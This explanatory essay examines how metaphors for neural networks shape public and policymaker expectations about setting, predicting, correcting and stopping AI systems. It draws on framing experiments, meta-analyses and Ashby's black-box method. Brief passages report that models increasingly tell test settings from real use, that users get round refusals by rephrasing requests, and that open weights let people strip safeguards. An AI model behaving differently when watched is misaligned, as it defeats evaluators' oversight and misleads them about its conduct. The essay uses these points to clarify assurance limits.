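# How metaphors for neural networks shape what the public and policymakers expect of AI control

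## Neural networks, control and explanatory metaphors

A neural network is a computer program that uses a very large set of numbers to turn an input, such as a question or a photograph, into an output. An automatic procedure adjusts these numbers over many examples until the outputs are close to what the developers want, so the developers do not choose each number themselves. Neural networks now write text, produce images, translate and operate other software.

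Few of the people who use or regulate neural networks have seen the arithmetic behind them. Most rely on explanatory metaphors, which explain how an unfamiliar thing works by comparing it with a familiar one. Journalists, scientists and officials describe a neural network as a black box, an engine, a brain or a mirror, and each comparison affects who people expect to be in charge of the system and what they expect an expert to find by opening it. An engine has a designer who knows what every part is for, so a legislator who has heard only that comparison may expect a manufacturer to explain any fault. One who has heard only the brain comparison may doubt that anybody can, since nobody designed the brain and its owner has intentions. Readers need some idea of how a network works to judge these expectations, and its smallest part is simple enough to calculate by hand.

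### From one unit to a trained model

A network consists of many copies of one small calculation, the artificial unit or "neuron". The unit multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the products, adds one more number called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is the bias. A large weight makes an input count for more, and a negative weight makes it count against. The bias can act as a threshold that the inputs must overcome before the unit responds, as *An introduction to Neural Networks for Physicists* (2025) explains. One common choice of f returns the sum unchanged if it is positive and zero otherwise.

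A unit that scores email as junk might have two inputs. The first is 1 if the sender is unknown, as it is here. The second is the share of the message's words that also appear in the recipient's own letters, here 0.5. If the weights are 0.8 and −0.4 and the bias is −0.3, the sum is 0.8 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.3. Because the sum is positive, the unit outputs it unchanged.

If the recipient marks this message as junk, the right output was 1, and the unit fell short by 0.7. A simple training rule changes each weight by the error times that weight's input times a small step size, here 0.1. The first weight rises by 0.07 to 0.87 and the second by 0.035 to −0.365. The bias, which the rule treats as a weight whose input is always 1, rises to −0.23. The same message now scores about 0.46. The procedure adjusted these three numbers using an example the recipient had labelled, without anyone writing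 a rule about unknown senders.

The inputs have tidy labels for convenience. Donner, Geary and colleagues (2026), in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch*, use a similar toy example that sorts pictures of dogs, bears and humans by their paws and fur, and they warn that it is "a cartoon of a caricature". In a real network, no unit is set up to detect fur before training. The network learns to respond to patterns in the data, and people may later recognise some of those patterns as features they can name.

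In a full network, the outputs of one layer of units become the inputs of the next. Training works backwards from the error at the final layer, calculating how much each weight contributed to the error, and then adjusts all the weights. In an image network, early layers may come to respond to edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers to faces or objects, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

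The report describes how developers build a general-purpose model, the kind behind a chatbot, in stages. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the training procedure adjusts the weights over billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Developers may train it further on chosen examples, reward answers people prefer and penalise those they dislike, or reward answers that a computer can verify, as in mathematics. They alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specification.

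Nobody writes a model's rules by hand, but people still shape how it behaves. They collect and filter the training data, decide which answers earn a reward, and choose when to stop training. They also surround the finished model with ordinary software, such as a filter that blocks harmful requests, and that software does contain hand-written rules.

### Four parts of control

Control here means people's ability to set, predict, correct and stop what an AI system does. In everyday talk, people don't distinguish these abilities because they usually have all of them with familiar machines, but with neural networks they often have some without the others.

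Developers set a model's behaviour indirectly. A company that wants its model to refuse to help with weapons can reward refusals in post-training and test how reliably the model refuses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

Predicting a large model's behaviour is harder. A pocket calculator is enough to predict the junk-mail unit's output, but the practical way to learn what a model with billions of weights will do with an input is to run it, and the result covers only that input. Developers therefore test on samples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which test results before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. One cause is that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use, so good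 conduct in a test is weaker evidence than it seems.

Correcting a model usually means training it further, and the toy unit shows how this differs from replacing a faulty part. A second message might also come from an unknown sender but be written entirely in familiar words, perhaps by a colleague with a new address. Its second input is 1. The update that corrected the first message raises this harmless message's score from 0.1 to 0.275, closer to being sent to junk, because the unit uses the same weights for both. Developers of large models test again after each change to look for such side effects.

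Whether anyone can stop a system depends largely on where its weights are. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off, but if it has published the weights for download, it cannot recall them, and anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards and run the model unobserved. People also have less time to step in before a mistake does harm when the system is an AI agent, which carries out a series of actions with little supervision.

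### Understanding a system and controlling it

Interpretability is research that explains a network's behaviour from its internal computations, which takes more than access to the weights. A reader can say in a sentence what the junk-mail unit does with its three numbers, but an inspector with a printout of a large model's weights would have every number and almost no explanation. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still described the inner workings of general-purpose models as poorly understood.

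Assurance is evidence that justifies confidence that a system will behave acceptably in stated conditions. It may draw on interpretability, tests, records of how the system has behaved in use, and what is known about the safeguards around it. If a researcher shows exactly why a model gave a safe answer to one question, that supports assurance about other questions only to the extent that the same computations produce those answers, which the researcher would have to show separately. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes how developers combine safeguards in training, at deployment and in later monitoring to limit the damage when one of them fails.

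Understanding a system and controlling it are each possible without the other. If a researcher traced the computations that lead a downloadable model to give instructions for a poison, that would not change the copies already on other people's computers. Conversely, developers who train a model on human feedback change its behaviour without knowing which computations they have altered, and a technician can shut down a server without knowing anything about the model on it. Understanding does help with control, because an engineer who knows where a fault arises has a better chance of removing it without side effects. But this benefit has to be demonstrated in each case, and people who compare a neural network with a familiar machine tend to assume it.

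### How a metaphor carries expectations

The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson made the best-known case that metaphor belongs to thought as well as to language. *Metaphors We Live By* (Lakoff and Johnson, 2003; first published in 1980) defines the essence of metaphor as "understanding and experiencing one kind of thing in terms of another". English speakers treat argument as war when they attack positions, defend claims, and win or lose. The comparison captures something real about arguments, but it draws attention away from the time the other person is also giving up in an effort to be understood. The fit is always partial. People talk about spending and wasting time as they do money, for example, but they can't get time back.

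What decides which features cross over? The psychologist Dedre Gentner gave an exact answer. Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, starts by pairing the objects in the source, the familiar thing, with objects in the target, the thing to explain. In "the atom is like the solar system", the sun pairs with the nucleus and a planet with an electron. People then discard the attributes of single objects and try to keep the relations between objects:

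- YELLOW(sun) does not carry over to the nucleus.
- REVOLVES AROUND(planet, sun) becomes REVOLVES AROUND(electron, nucleus).

An analogy carries over only some relations. The sun is more massive and hotter than a planet, but only "more massive than" applies to the atom. Gentner's explanation is that people prefer relations that belong to a connected system. A change in mass, attraction, distance or orbit alters the others, while temperature does not affect the orbit.

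This preference for connected systems makes metaphors useful for teaching but also risky. When the source contains a piece of the system that the target seems to lack, people add it to the target. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, calls these additions candidate inferences. They are a metaphor's implications, the things people infer about the target because they are true of the source, and they are not guaranteed to be correct. Gentner says they must fit the rest of the comparison and must not contradict what is already known about the target, and they should be relevant to the reasoner's goal if there is one. The inference that electrons travel in orbits as planets do fails the check against known facts, since physicists no longer think this is true. Newcomers, who most need explanatory metaphors, are also the least able to test them, because someone who knows only the comparison cannot notice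 the error.

Even a literally true comparison can mislead. Baria and Cross (2021), in *The brain is a computer is a brain*, point out that a gun is a hole-puncher. An engineer might learn something from that comparison, but an institution that promoted it to the public would have to reconsider if people began using rifles to punch holes in documents. A comparison can also suggest how to respond. Betz and Stevens (2013), in *Analogical Reasoning and Cyber Security*, discuss the phrase "digital 9/11", which associates a computer attack with both urban catastrophe and the political response to the 2001 attacks.

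Technical terms are not a neutral alternative, because "neural" network and machine "learning" are themselves metaphors, as HIIG's *AI as a flying blue brain* (2022) observes. Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, a survey of recent studies, reports a warning from design researchers that "learning" may suggest a human ability to generalise. In the junk-mail example, the learning consisted only of adding 0.07, 0.035 and 0.07 to three numbers.

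Listeners may not draw every implication that a metaphor's source contains. The FrameWorks Institute, which tests metaphors for social campaigns, cautions that specialists cannot reliably predict from intuition how large numbers of people will respond to a metaphor. Measuring the size of such effects requires experiments.

### A worked example: the computer virus

Computing already has a decades-old metaphor, the virus, that has influenced how people defend their machines. *Defeating Digital Viruses* (Baines, 2023) traces it to a 1970 short story by Gregory Benford in which a program called VACCINE removes a malicious program called VIRUS. Fred Cohen brought the term into academic computer science. In *Experiments with Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1984) writes that he conceived of a virus on 3 November 1983 as an experiment to present at a weekly security seminar. Cohen (1987) defines a virus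 as a program that "infects" other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, possibly changed.

The mapping is good by Gentner's standard. The malicious program pairs with the virus, the program it modifies with the host, and the sharing of files with contact between people. The relations form a connected system in which contact allows infection and infected hosts infect others, so the infection grows. This has several useful implications, including that separating infected machines should slow the spread. Baines describes a public-health model of computer security that includes quarantine, mandatory reporting and early detection. A column in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, raises the question of whether computers with signs of infection should stay in quarantine until someone cleans them.

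Cohen openly drew an implication from the biological analogy and then checked it, as Gentner recommends. Preventing viruses might be infeasible if people wanted to keep sharing programs widely, so Cohen (1984) reasoned in *Cure of Computer Viruses* that "the biological analogy leads us to the possibility of cure". A cure depends on detection, so Cohen asked whether some procedure could examine any program and correctly determine whether it was a virus, and proved that none can. If such a procedure existed, somebody could write a program that runs it on itself, infects other programs if the verdict is "not a virus", and does nothing if the verdict is "virus". The verdict would be wrong either way. Scanners can still recognise viruses that have already been catalogued, but that is much less than the medical comparison might lead people to expect. Cohen found that the provably safe policy was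 isolation.

Comparing malicious software to influenza leaves out the programmer, because influenza has no author or purpose. A post in Communications of the ACM (2020) compares the two kinds of virus point by point and finds that they enter a host and copy themselves in closely similar ways. They differ in mutation, which is random in biology but the work of a person in malicious software. The hostility also comes from the programmer, and the post suggests that the proper counterpart of the microbe may be the programmer and code together. The security blog Errata Security (2011) describes attackers who pick a victim, find out which anti-virus product it uses and design a virus to evade it. Citing Verizon's analysis of data breaches, the blog puts 97% of serious infections in this targeted class. Hygiene and vaccination are reasonable defences against something that spreads blindly, but they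 are weaker against an opponent who has studied them.

The public-health model that Baines reproduces lists law enforcement alongside quarantine and incident response, although an ordinary epidemic has no culprit for the police to look for. The people who drew up the list knew enough about computer crime to add what the metaphor had left out. A reader who knew only the metaphor would have had no reason to include law enforcement.

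The virus example suggests what to ask of the comparisons people use for neural networks. Four questions cover the parts of control and the value of looking inside:

1. Who set the behaviour? For influenza the answer is nobody, and for a computer virus it is the author. A neural network falls somewhere between, because its developers choose the data and the rewards while the training procedure sets the weights.
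2. What can people change? A comparison may suggest separate parts that a mechanic could replace, or a character that is fixed for good. Neither describes a set of weights that further training can alter all at once.
3. How do people correct the system or stop it? The answer should say who is able to do it, since the developer of a downloadable model and the person running a copy are in different positions.
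4. What would an inspection show? It might show the numbers, an explanation of one answer, or evidence about how the system will behave in conditions nobody has tried yet.

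## How much metaphors change opinion in experiments

Psychologists have also tested whether the virus metaphor changes what people want done about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave readers a short report on rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half of them read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting it. The reports were otherwise identical, including the crime figures, so if the two groups recommend different policies, the wording is the likely cause. A difference in judgment caused by how the same facts are described is called a framing effect.

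### Crime as a beast or a virus

To establish what each metaphor implied, the researchers first asked 28 people how a city should deal with a real virus or a real wild animal. People wanted to trace the virus to its source, teach residents to protect themselves and perhaps develop a vaccine, while for the animal they wanted a hunting party. When applied to crime, the virus metaphor therefore implies social reform, such as better schools and less poverty, and the beast metaphor implies enforcement through police and prisons.

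In the first experiment, 485 students wrote down what Addison should do. Enforcement made up 74% of the proposals from people who had read about a beast and 56% of those from people who had read about a virus. In a second experiment, with 253 Americans recruited online, the reports differed by only one word, in the opening sentence, and the shares were 71% and 54%.

The gap disappeared when people saw the words "beast" and "virus" only outside the report. Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked another group for a synonym of one of the words, then showed them a report containing neither, and 64% and 65% favoured enforcement. The metaphor's position in the report also mattered when readers chose which part of the city's affairs to investigate. When the metaphor opened the report, 40% of the beast group and 22% of the virus group picked police or prisons. When it came in the last sentence, the shares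 were 31% and 36%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers propose that an early metaphor guides how people read the ambiguous phrases that follow, such as the city's weakened "defense systems". This fits Gentner's view that people carry over connected relations rather than isolated features.

People can evidently notice a metaphor, or forget it, without thinking that it affected them. When asked which part of a crime report had influenced them most, only 3% to 15% of readers chose the metaphor, depending on the experiment, and most chose the statistics. In follow-up experiments reported in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013) asked people to fill in the missing word in "Crime is a _____ ravaging the city of Addison", and 47% remembered the metaphor or something close to it. Those who had forgotten it were about as likely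 to have chosen a policy that matched it (56%) as those who remembered it (54%).

The 2013 experiments also gave people a list of four or five policies instead of asking for free answers, which is closer to how voters and legislators choose among proposals. Across 939 people, 42% of the beast group and 31% of the virus group ranked an enforcement policy first. Democrats and Independents accounted for the difference. Among Republicans, of whom there were only 155, the beast group was slightly less likely than the virus group to rank enforcement first.

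In 2011 Thibodeau and Boroditsky compared the effect of metaphor with that of party affiliation. In two of their experiments, the choice of metaphor shifted support for enforcement by 18 to 22 percentage points, while Republicans differed from everyone else by about 8 points. If that held generally, a speaker's choice of metaphor would affect listeners' opinions more than their party affiliation does.

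### Four experiments with no metaphor effect

Comparing the two groups can't show which metaphor changed people's opinions. The beast metaphor may have made people harsher, the virus metaphor may have made them milder, or both may have shifted opinions in the same direction by different amounts. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, therefore added a third version of the report that called crime a "problem". In two of their four experiments, they also asked people to rank the policies both before and after reading.

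They also suspected that the supposed one-word effect might depend on supporting imagery throughout the paragraph, since phrases such as "in good shape" and "regain its strength" could extend either metaphor. Half of their participants read a version that replaced these phrases with plainer ones.

Steen and colleagues ran the first experiment in the Netherlands, replacing Addison with the real city of Almere, and the other three in the United States. They scored each person from 0 to 2 by counting how many of that person's top two policies were enforcement policies. The metaphor made no detectable difference in any experiment, with or without the supporting imagery. In the fourth and largest, with 1,026 people, the average score was 1.05 for the beast, 1.09 for the virus and 1.10 for the plain "problem". The result was the same when they counted only first choices, as the original researchers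 had done.

The size of the fourth experiment matters because the first three, with about 250 people each, had less than a 30% chance of detecting a small effect. Steen and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 967 people for an 80% chance.

Opinion did shift between the two rankings. In the first American experiment, the average score rose from 0.75 before reading to 1.15 after, whichever word people had seen. Steen and colleagues suggest that reading about crime makes people favour enforcement. That is plausible, but the first ranking was about the country's top ten cities and the second was about Addison, so the rise may partly reflect the change in question.

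### The reply and the neighbourhood watch

Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied a year later in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015). Much of the paper concerns one item in the list of policies, a proposal for neighbourhood watch programmes and community outreach, which both teams had counted as enforcement. In 2011 a panel of 35 people had placed it at 59 on a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement). In 2014 a new panel of 242 placed it at 37, while ratings of the other four policies barely changed. The new panel also tended to match it with the virus metaphor rather than the beast metaphor.

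The neighbourhood watch was the most popular choice in the critics' fourth experiment, so the result depends heavily on how it is classified. Thibodeau and Boroditsky added a new sample of 526 people to the 350 in that experiment who had read the original text with one of the two metaphors. In the combined group, 32% of virus readers and 20% of beast readers put the neighbourhood watch first. If it counts as enforcement, the virus metaphor appears to make people more punitive, with about 61% of virus readers choosing enforcement compared with 54% of beast readers, the reverse of the original finding. If it counts as reform, the effect runs in the original direction, with 34.0% of beast readers and 29.6% of virus readers choosing enforcement.

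Independent evidence supports the reclassification, and the two groups' raw choices did differ by more than chance would explain. But Thibodeau and Boroditsky say they discovered the pattern in the critics' data, so they had not predicted it. The economic policy, which is plainly a reform, was somewhat more popular with beast readers, contrary to the theory. The recoded gap of 4.4 points is also only about 1.4 times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference), and researchers usually want about two. The reported effect comes from a statistical model that also takes account of politics, age and sex. Because that model allows the metaphor to affect men and women differently, its main estimate applies to women. The estimate for men is almost exactly zero, though the difference between the sexes could be due to chance.

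A second new experiment avoided the disputed item. It gave 521 people only two options, more street patrols or better education with after-school programmes. Of those who read the beast metaphor, 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% of those who read the virus metaphor. Thibodeau and Boroditsky report that 54.4% of all answers matched the metaphor, statistically significantly more than half. A direct comparison of the two groups is less conclusive, because a 7.6-point gap in a sample this size is compatible with a true difference of about −1 to 16 points.

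They also objected to the critics' neutral version, "crime is a problem." People rated it as much less severe than either metaphor (58 on a 100-point scale, against about 80 and 78) and as a far more common way to talk. Changing the noun therefore changes several things at once, and no wording provides a neutral baseline. The objection is sound, but it does not explain the critics' main result. Steen and colleagues could compare people who read the beast metaphor with people who read the virus metaphor without using the neutral group, and they found no difference under the original coding.

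*A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* (Christmann and Göhring, 2016) repeated the first experiment with 115 people in Germany, mostly students, and the results were inconclusive. Readers of the beast version proposed more enforcement, but the difference was reliable only on a lenient test for a difference in the predicted direction, and only when the 26% of answers that mixed both approaches equally were left out. When those answers were counted as in the original study, the difference was no longer reliable. The study also compared "crime is like a virus" with "crime is a virus" and found no overall difference between the two wordings, though the groups were too small to rule one out.

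A metaphor at the start of this particular text probably shifts opinion by a few percentage points. The gap between the beast and virus groups was about 18 points in the first experiment, 11 in the pooled experiments of 2013 and between 4 and 8 in the 2015 data. A researcher needs at least 1,000 people across the two groups to have a good chance of detecting an effect as small as the one in the 2015 data. Neither team had that many in a single experiment, so it is unsurprising that one found a difference and the other did not.

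The 2015 data did not replicate the earlier comparison with party loyalty. Republicans were 10 to 20 points more likely than others to choose enforcement, while the metaphor accounted for 5 to 7 points. Thibodeau and Boroditsky reply that they changed only one word, and that politicians repeat and extend their metaphors. That may be right, but their first experiment used two metaphorical phrases and produced almost the same gap as the one-word version.

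### Pooling many experiments

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments into one estimate, so it depends less on the wording used in any one of them. *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor* (Sopory and Dillard, 2002) compared metaphorical messages with literal ones and found an average effect on attitudes of r = .07, where r is a correlation that would be 0 if the wording made no difference and 1 if it fully determined the answer. A meta-analysis of studies from 2001 to 2015 found a similar effect, r = .09.

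A correlation of .09 is easier to picture as a vote. Suppose two equally large groups read different versions of a message and opinion overall is evenly divided. Half of r goes on top of 50% in one group and comes off 50% in the other:

- metaphorical version: 50% + 4.5% = 54.5% in favour
- literal version: 50% − 4.5% = 45.5% in favour

In groups of 100, that is a difference of nine people. It could decide a close referendum, but a campaigner could predict very little from it about how any particular reader will respond. On the same scale, the beast and virus results are about .18 in the first experiment, about .12 in the pooled 2013 experiments and about .08 in the two-option experiment, although these experiments compare one metaphor with another rather than with literal wording.

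If one metaphor pushes opinion up a little and another pushes it down a little, people who read the two metaphors will differ more from each other than either group does from people who read plain language. Two officials, one told that a neural network is an engine and the other that it is a brain, may therefore differ more in opinion than the pooled averages suggest.

Sopory and Dillard found a much larger effect, r = .42, when a single novel metaphor appeared early in a message, was not extended, and described a familiar subject. The finding about early position agrees with the Addison experiments. But the figure is hard to apply to AI, because people usually need a metaphor for neural networks when the subject is unfamiliar to them.

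The most detailed evidence on politics comes from 91 experiments with almost 35,000 participants, which researchers pooled to compare two kinds of metaphor. A journalist who writes of "battles" and "attacks" in an election is using metaphorical words. A journalist can also use the metaphorical concept of war without any military vocabulary, by describing the campaign as a series of tactical moves against an enemy. The researchers measured effects with d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual answers spread). Metaphorical words had an average effect of only d = 0.04, while metaphorical concepts had an effect of 0.22.

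The larger figure may overstate the effect of metaphor, because an article organised around tactics contains different facts from one organised around policies, and some of its influence may come from what the journalist chose to report. Still, the figure suggests that extended metaphors deserve more attention than single words. Someone who calls a neural network an engine once, in passing, has probably changed few minds. An explanation that lists components, assigns each a function and describes a technician who can replace them uses the whole concept of an engine, even if the word never appears.

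In these experiments, metaphors changed beliefs more than attitudes (0.29 against 0.10) and had no reliable effect on what people intended to do. Expectations about who controls an AI system are beliefs, so the estimate for beliefs is the most relevant one, but it rests on only 23 experiments and has a plausible range of 0.12 to 0.46. Experiments published in journals showed larger effects than those in dissertations and other outlets (0.13 against 0.05). That gap could be chance, or it could mean that weak results are harder to publish and the true averages are lower than these estimates.

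Ahrens, Burgers and Zhong (2022), in *Evaluating the Influence of Metaphor in News on Foreign-Policy Support*, describe the effects in the meta-analyses as small and variable, and argue that researchers should ask when, how and for whom a metaphor persuades. In three experiments, they gave people an opinion article calling for United Nations intervention between two invented countries. Different versions described the region as "trapped", "entangled" or "involved" in war. In the longer article, the less familiar metaphors made readers rate the text's quality higher, and readers who rated it higher viewed the policy more favourably. In two experiments with a shorter article, readers instead noticed the novelty of the metaphors, liked the text more and then supported the policy more. The researchers did not control readers' opinions of the text, so the link between those opinions and support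 for the policy is a correlation in all three experiments and may have other causes.

### Rival descriptions and settled opinions

Most of these experiments show people one description and question them within minutes. In public debate, people already have opinions and also hear opponents' descriptions. Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, pooled 138 experiments on all kinds of political framing, not only metaphor. The average effect on attitudes was d = 0.41, much larger than for metaphor alone. The effect was 0.11 on behaviour, and 0.18 when people also saw a competing frame.

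The table shows the main estimates as results of the same imaginary vote. The formula r = d ÷ √(d² + 4) converts d to r, assuming two groups of equal size.

| Comparison | Reported effect | Equivalent vote |
|---|---|---|
| Metaphor against literal wording, attitudes (Sopory and Dillard) | r = .07 | 53.5% to 46.5% |
| The same, under the most favourable conditions | r = .42 | 71% to 29% |
| Metaphor against literal wording, studies from 2001 to 2015 | r = .09 | 54.5% to 45.5% |
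| Metaphorical words in politics | d = 0.04 | 51% to 49% |
| Metaphorical concepts in politics | d = 0.22 | 55.5% to 44.5% |
| Political frames of all kinds, attitudes (Amsalem and Zoizner) | d = 0.41 | 60% to 40% |
| Political frames of all kinds, behaviour | d = 0.11 | 53% to 47% |
| Political frames with a competing frame present | d = 0.18 | 54.5% to 45.5% |

A rival frame may help because it makes the implications of both visible. In one of the 2013 experiments on crime, people learned that one official called crime a beast and another called it a virus, and had to guess which policy each supported. They assigned an enforcement policy to the official who said "beast" 87% of the time and to the one who said "virus" 40% of the time. Most people could work out what each metaphor implied when they saw both. Thibodeau and Boroditsky did not test whether this protected them from being influenced,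 but a reader who can state what a metaphor implies can at least ask whether it is true.

Established loyalties can completely override framing. *Reality Bites* (Bechtel and colleagues, 2015) reports a survey experiment conducted during a heated Swiss referendum on immigration. Voters responded to arguments and party cues by falling back on their existing party attachments, whichever side the message favored. Opinions about the inner workings of neural networks are probably less settled than opinions about immigration, so wording could affect them more, but only experiments on descriptions of AI can test this inference.

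### Felt and actual understanding

Metaphors can do more than persuade. People who use one to explain a technical subject usually want their audience to understand it, but people can feel they understand a subject when they don't.

An experiment with 510 British adults measured perceived and actual understanding separately. Each person read a short article, laid out like a Wikipedia entry, about the greenhouse effect, carbon footprints or greenwashing (misleading advertising about a company's environmental record). One version kept to the metaphor already in the term, so the article on the greenhouse effect compared the atmosphere to a garden greenhouse throughout. A second version mixed metaphors, with a blanket in one paragraph and an orchestra in the next. A third used none. Participants rated how well they had understood the text, then filled in blanks in five sentences about it.

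| Version of the article | Felt understanding (1 to 7) | Correct answers (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| One consistent metaphor | 5.44 | 3.08 |
| Mixed metaphors | 5.18 | 3.05 |
| No metaphor | 5.02 | 3.30 |

Of the three groups, readers of the consistent metaphor felt they understood the most, but they did not answer more questions correctly. The group without metaphors scored highest, though the differences in scores were small enough to be due to chance. People who felt surer of their understanding did not score reliably better.

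This result is limited because filling in blanks tests memory for a text more than the ability to reason with it, and a good metaphor might help with reasoning. The participants were also fairly well informed about sustainability, so they had less to learn. In other experiments, comparing carbon dioxide in the atmosphere to water in a bathtub helped people estimate how far emissions must fall, although most still got the figure wrong. Comparing the greenhouse effect to a parked car with its windows up or down, however, left readers with lower test scores than a literal text did. Whether a metaphor teaches anything seems to depend on the comparison and on what people have to do with it afterwards.

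For assurance, this gap between how well people think they understand a system and how well they do may matter more than a shift of a few points in opinion. A fluent explanation can raise people's confidence in a system without adding any evidence that it will behave acceptably. A legislator who has heard one consistent comparison for a neural network may come away satisfied, and so may the expert who gave it, since the legislator's apparent understanding is the only feedback either of them has. Because the metaphor made the explanation clearer, asking whether it was clear will not expose the problem.

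A better check is to ask people to predict whether retraining a model to correct its answer to one question could change its answers to others. Someone who pictures a mechanic replacing a faulty part will probably say no, but the correct answer is yes, as it was for the junk-mail unit.

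## The black box

Calling a neural network a black box tells people that its inner workings are hidden, but not how it works. What people infer about control depends on which of two meanings they know. Engineers use the term for a device they can test and operate without opening it, while in popular use it means a system that nobody can hold to account until somebody opens it.

### The engineer's sealed box

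The term "black box" comes from a problem in electrical engineering. An engineer must work out what is inside a sealed box by applying any voltage to its input terminals and watching its output terminals. In 1956 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby devoted a chapter to the problem in a textbook on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. One of his examples was a secret bomb-sight that had developed a fault, where somebody had to decide, without breaking the seal, whether to repair or scrap it.

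Ashby's method was to record every input with the output that followed, and then look for regularities. If the same conditions always lead to the same result, the investigator can draw up a table that predicts what the device will do. Everything an outsider can learn is in that record. Ashby thought people deal with most things this way. A child learns to open a door by moving the handle and watching the latch, without seeing the mechanism between them. In this tradition, control requires a dependable link between action and result, and people can often find that link without looking inside.

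Before training, the junk-mail unit had weights of 0.8 and −0.4 and a bias of −0.3. A tester who could send it messages but not see these numbers would find that messages from known senders always score 0, and that messages from unknown senders score 0.5 minus 0.4 times the share of familiar words. That rule predicts the score of every possible message. But a unit with weights of 0.9 and −0.4 and a bias of −0.4 would give the same scores, so no such test could tell the two apart.

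The difference doesn't affect the units' predictions, which match on every input, but it can affect how they behave after correction. Suppose the recipient trains both units on the same junk message as before until each gives it a score of 1. The first unit's bias ends at about 0.01 and the second's at about −0.09. The first unit now gives a small junk score to a message from a known sender that contains no familiar words, while the second still gives it 0.

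Ashby also described two difficulties that apply to large networks. The first is that when an observer can't see part of a system, the same input may seem to produce different outputs, and the observer may need to know earlier inputs to make sense of them. A chatbot's answer can similarly depend on the earlier conversation, or on instructions from the company running it that the user never sees. The second is that a full record of a large system soon becomes impossible to collect. There are 10⁸⁰ ways to string together 20 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, so nobody will ever tabulate a language model's answers to all of them. For large systems, Ashby advised asking a narrower question.

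### From sealed device to hidden power

The best-known account of the popular sense of "black box" is *The Black Box Society* (2015), a book by the legal scholar Frank Pasquale about credit scoring, search engines and finance. Pasquale also draws on a second meaning of the term, the flight recorder in an aircraft. Companies record people's lives in detail but keep their own methods secret, because they want to and the law often allows it.

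*The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) describes the case of Eric Loomis, who received a six-year sentence based partly on an algorithm's assessment that he was likely to reoffend. He appealed, arguing that the algorithm was proprietary and so there was no way to learn how it had reached that assessment. A complete table of inputs and outputs would have satisfied Ashby's engineer, who wants to know what the device will do, but a defendant also wants to know whether the grounds for the decision were fair and whom to challenge about them.

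Debates about AI now usually use "black box" in its popular sense. According to *AI is Like…*, the Institute for Law & AI's survey of 55 analogies for AI, the term draws policymakers' attention to opacity, limits to explanation, a lack of accountability, and the risk that people lose control and understanding. Opacity alone does not mean a loss of control, since developers can retrain or switch off a model they can't interpret. But the engineer's sense can also mislead if it persuades an official that enough testing always makes examining a model's internals unnecessary.

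### Secrecy, access and unintelligibility

People call a neural network a black box for three different reasons, and each needs a different remedy. A company may keep the model, its training data or its methods secret from the public. An auditor may be able to send the model questions and read its answers but not examine the model itself. The model may also be unintelligible, so that even someone who has every weight can't explain what it does.

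A company might keep its model's weights secret from everyone except an auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI incidents, defines access by what an investigator can obtain, whatever their official role. The model's owner typically has the weights and training data. A business that deploys someone else's model has its own logs and the instructions it gave the model, while an outside regulator typically has only inputs and outputs. How closed a model is therefore depends on who is examining it, and anyone who calls it a black box should say who lacks access.

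A company can choose to give outsiders access to a model, or a law can require it, but access alone does not make the model intelligible. For example, developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can print out every multiplication behind an answer. The printout would not explain the answer, even if the developer also released the training data and methods.

The weight of −0.4 in the junk-mail unit is readable because its input has a label, the share of familiar words. Deep inside a large network, a unit's inputs come from other units and nobody has labelled them, so a weight of −0.4 means only that one unnamed quantity counts against another. Researchers can find recognisable patterns among these quantities, and some have explained in detail how networks perform simple tasks. But in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024)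 described scaling up such thorough analysis as still an open challenge.

Publishing the weights does help outsiders in other ways, by letting them retrain the model or use its internal values to search for inputs that make it fail. Casper and colleagues report that researchers first used an open model to develop several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose weights were not public. But publishing the weights also makes a model harder to stop.

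### What testing from outside can show

When testers can't examine or understand a model's internals, they can still count its failures. Suppose they send a model 10,000 requests and get no harmful answers. If each request has the same chance p of producing a harmful answer, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^10,000. The testers then find the value of p for which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

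(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.0003

If the true failure rate were above 3 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no failures in 10,000 trials would be less than 5%, so the testers can rule out higher rates with 95% confidence. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the upper bound at about 3 ÷ n after n trials without a failure.

This is good evidence for many purposes. But a service that handles a million similar requests a day could still produce 300 harmful answers in that time, at the highest rate consistent with the test results. To lower that bound to one in a million, the testers would need about three million clean trials.

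The calculation also depends on conditions that are easy to overlook:

- **Independence.** If the 10,000 requests are really 100 requests in 100 slightly different wordings, they may be worth little more than 100 trials. The bound would then be about 3 in 100.
- **Recognition of failures.** If the people or programs checking the answers miss half of the harmful ones, the bound doubles to 6 in 10,000.
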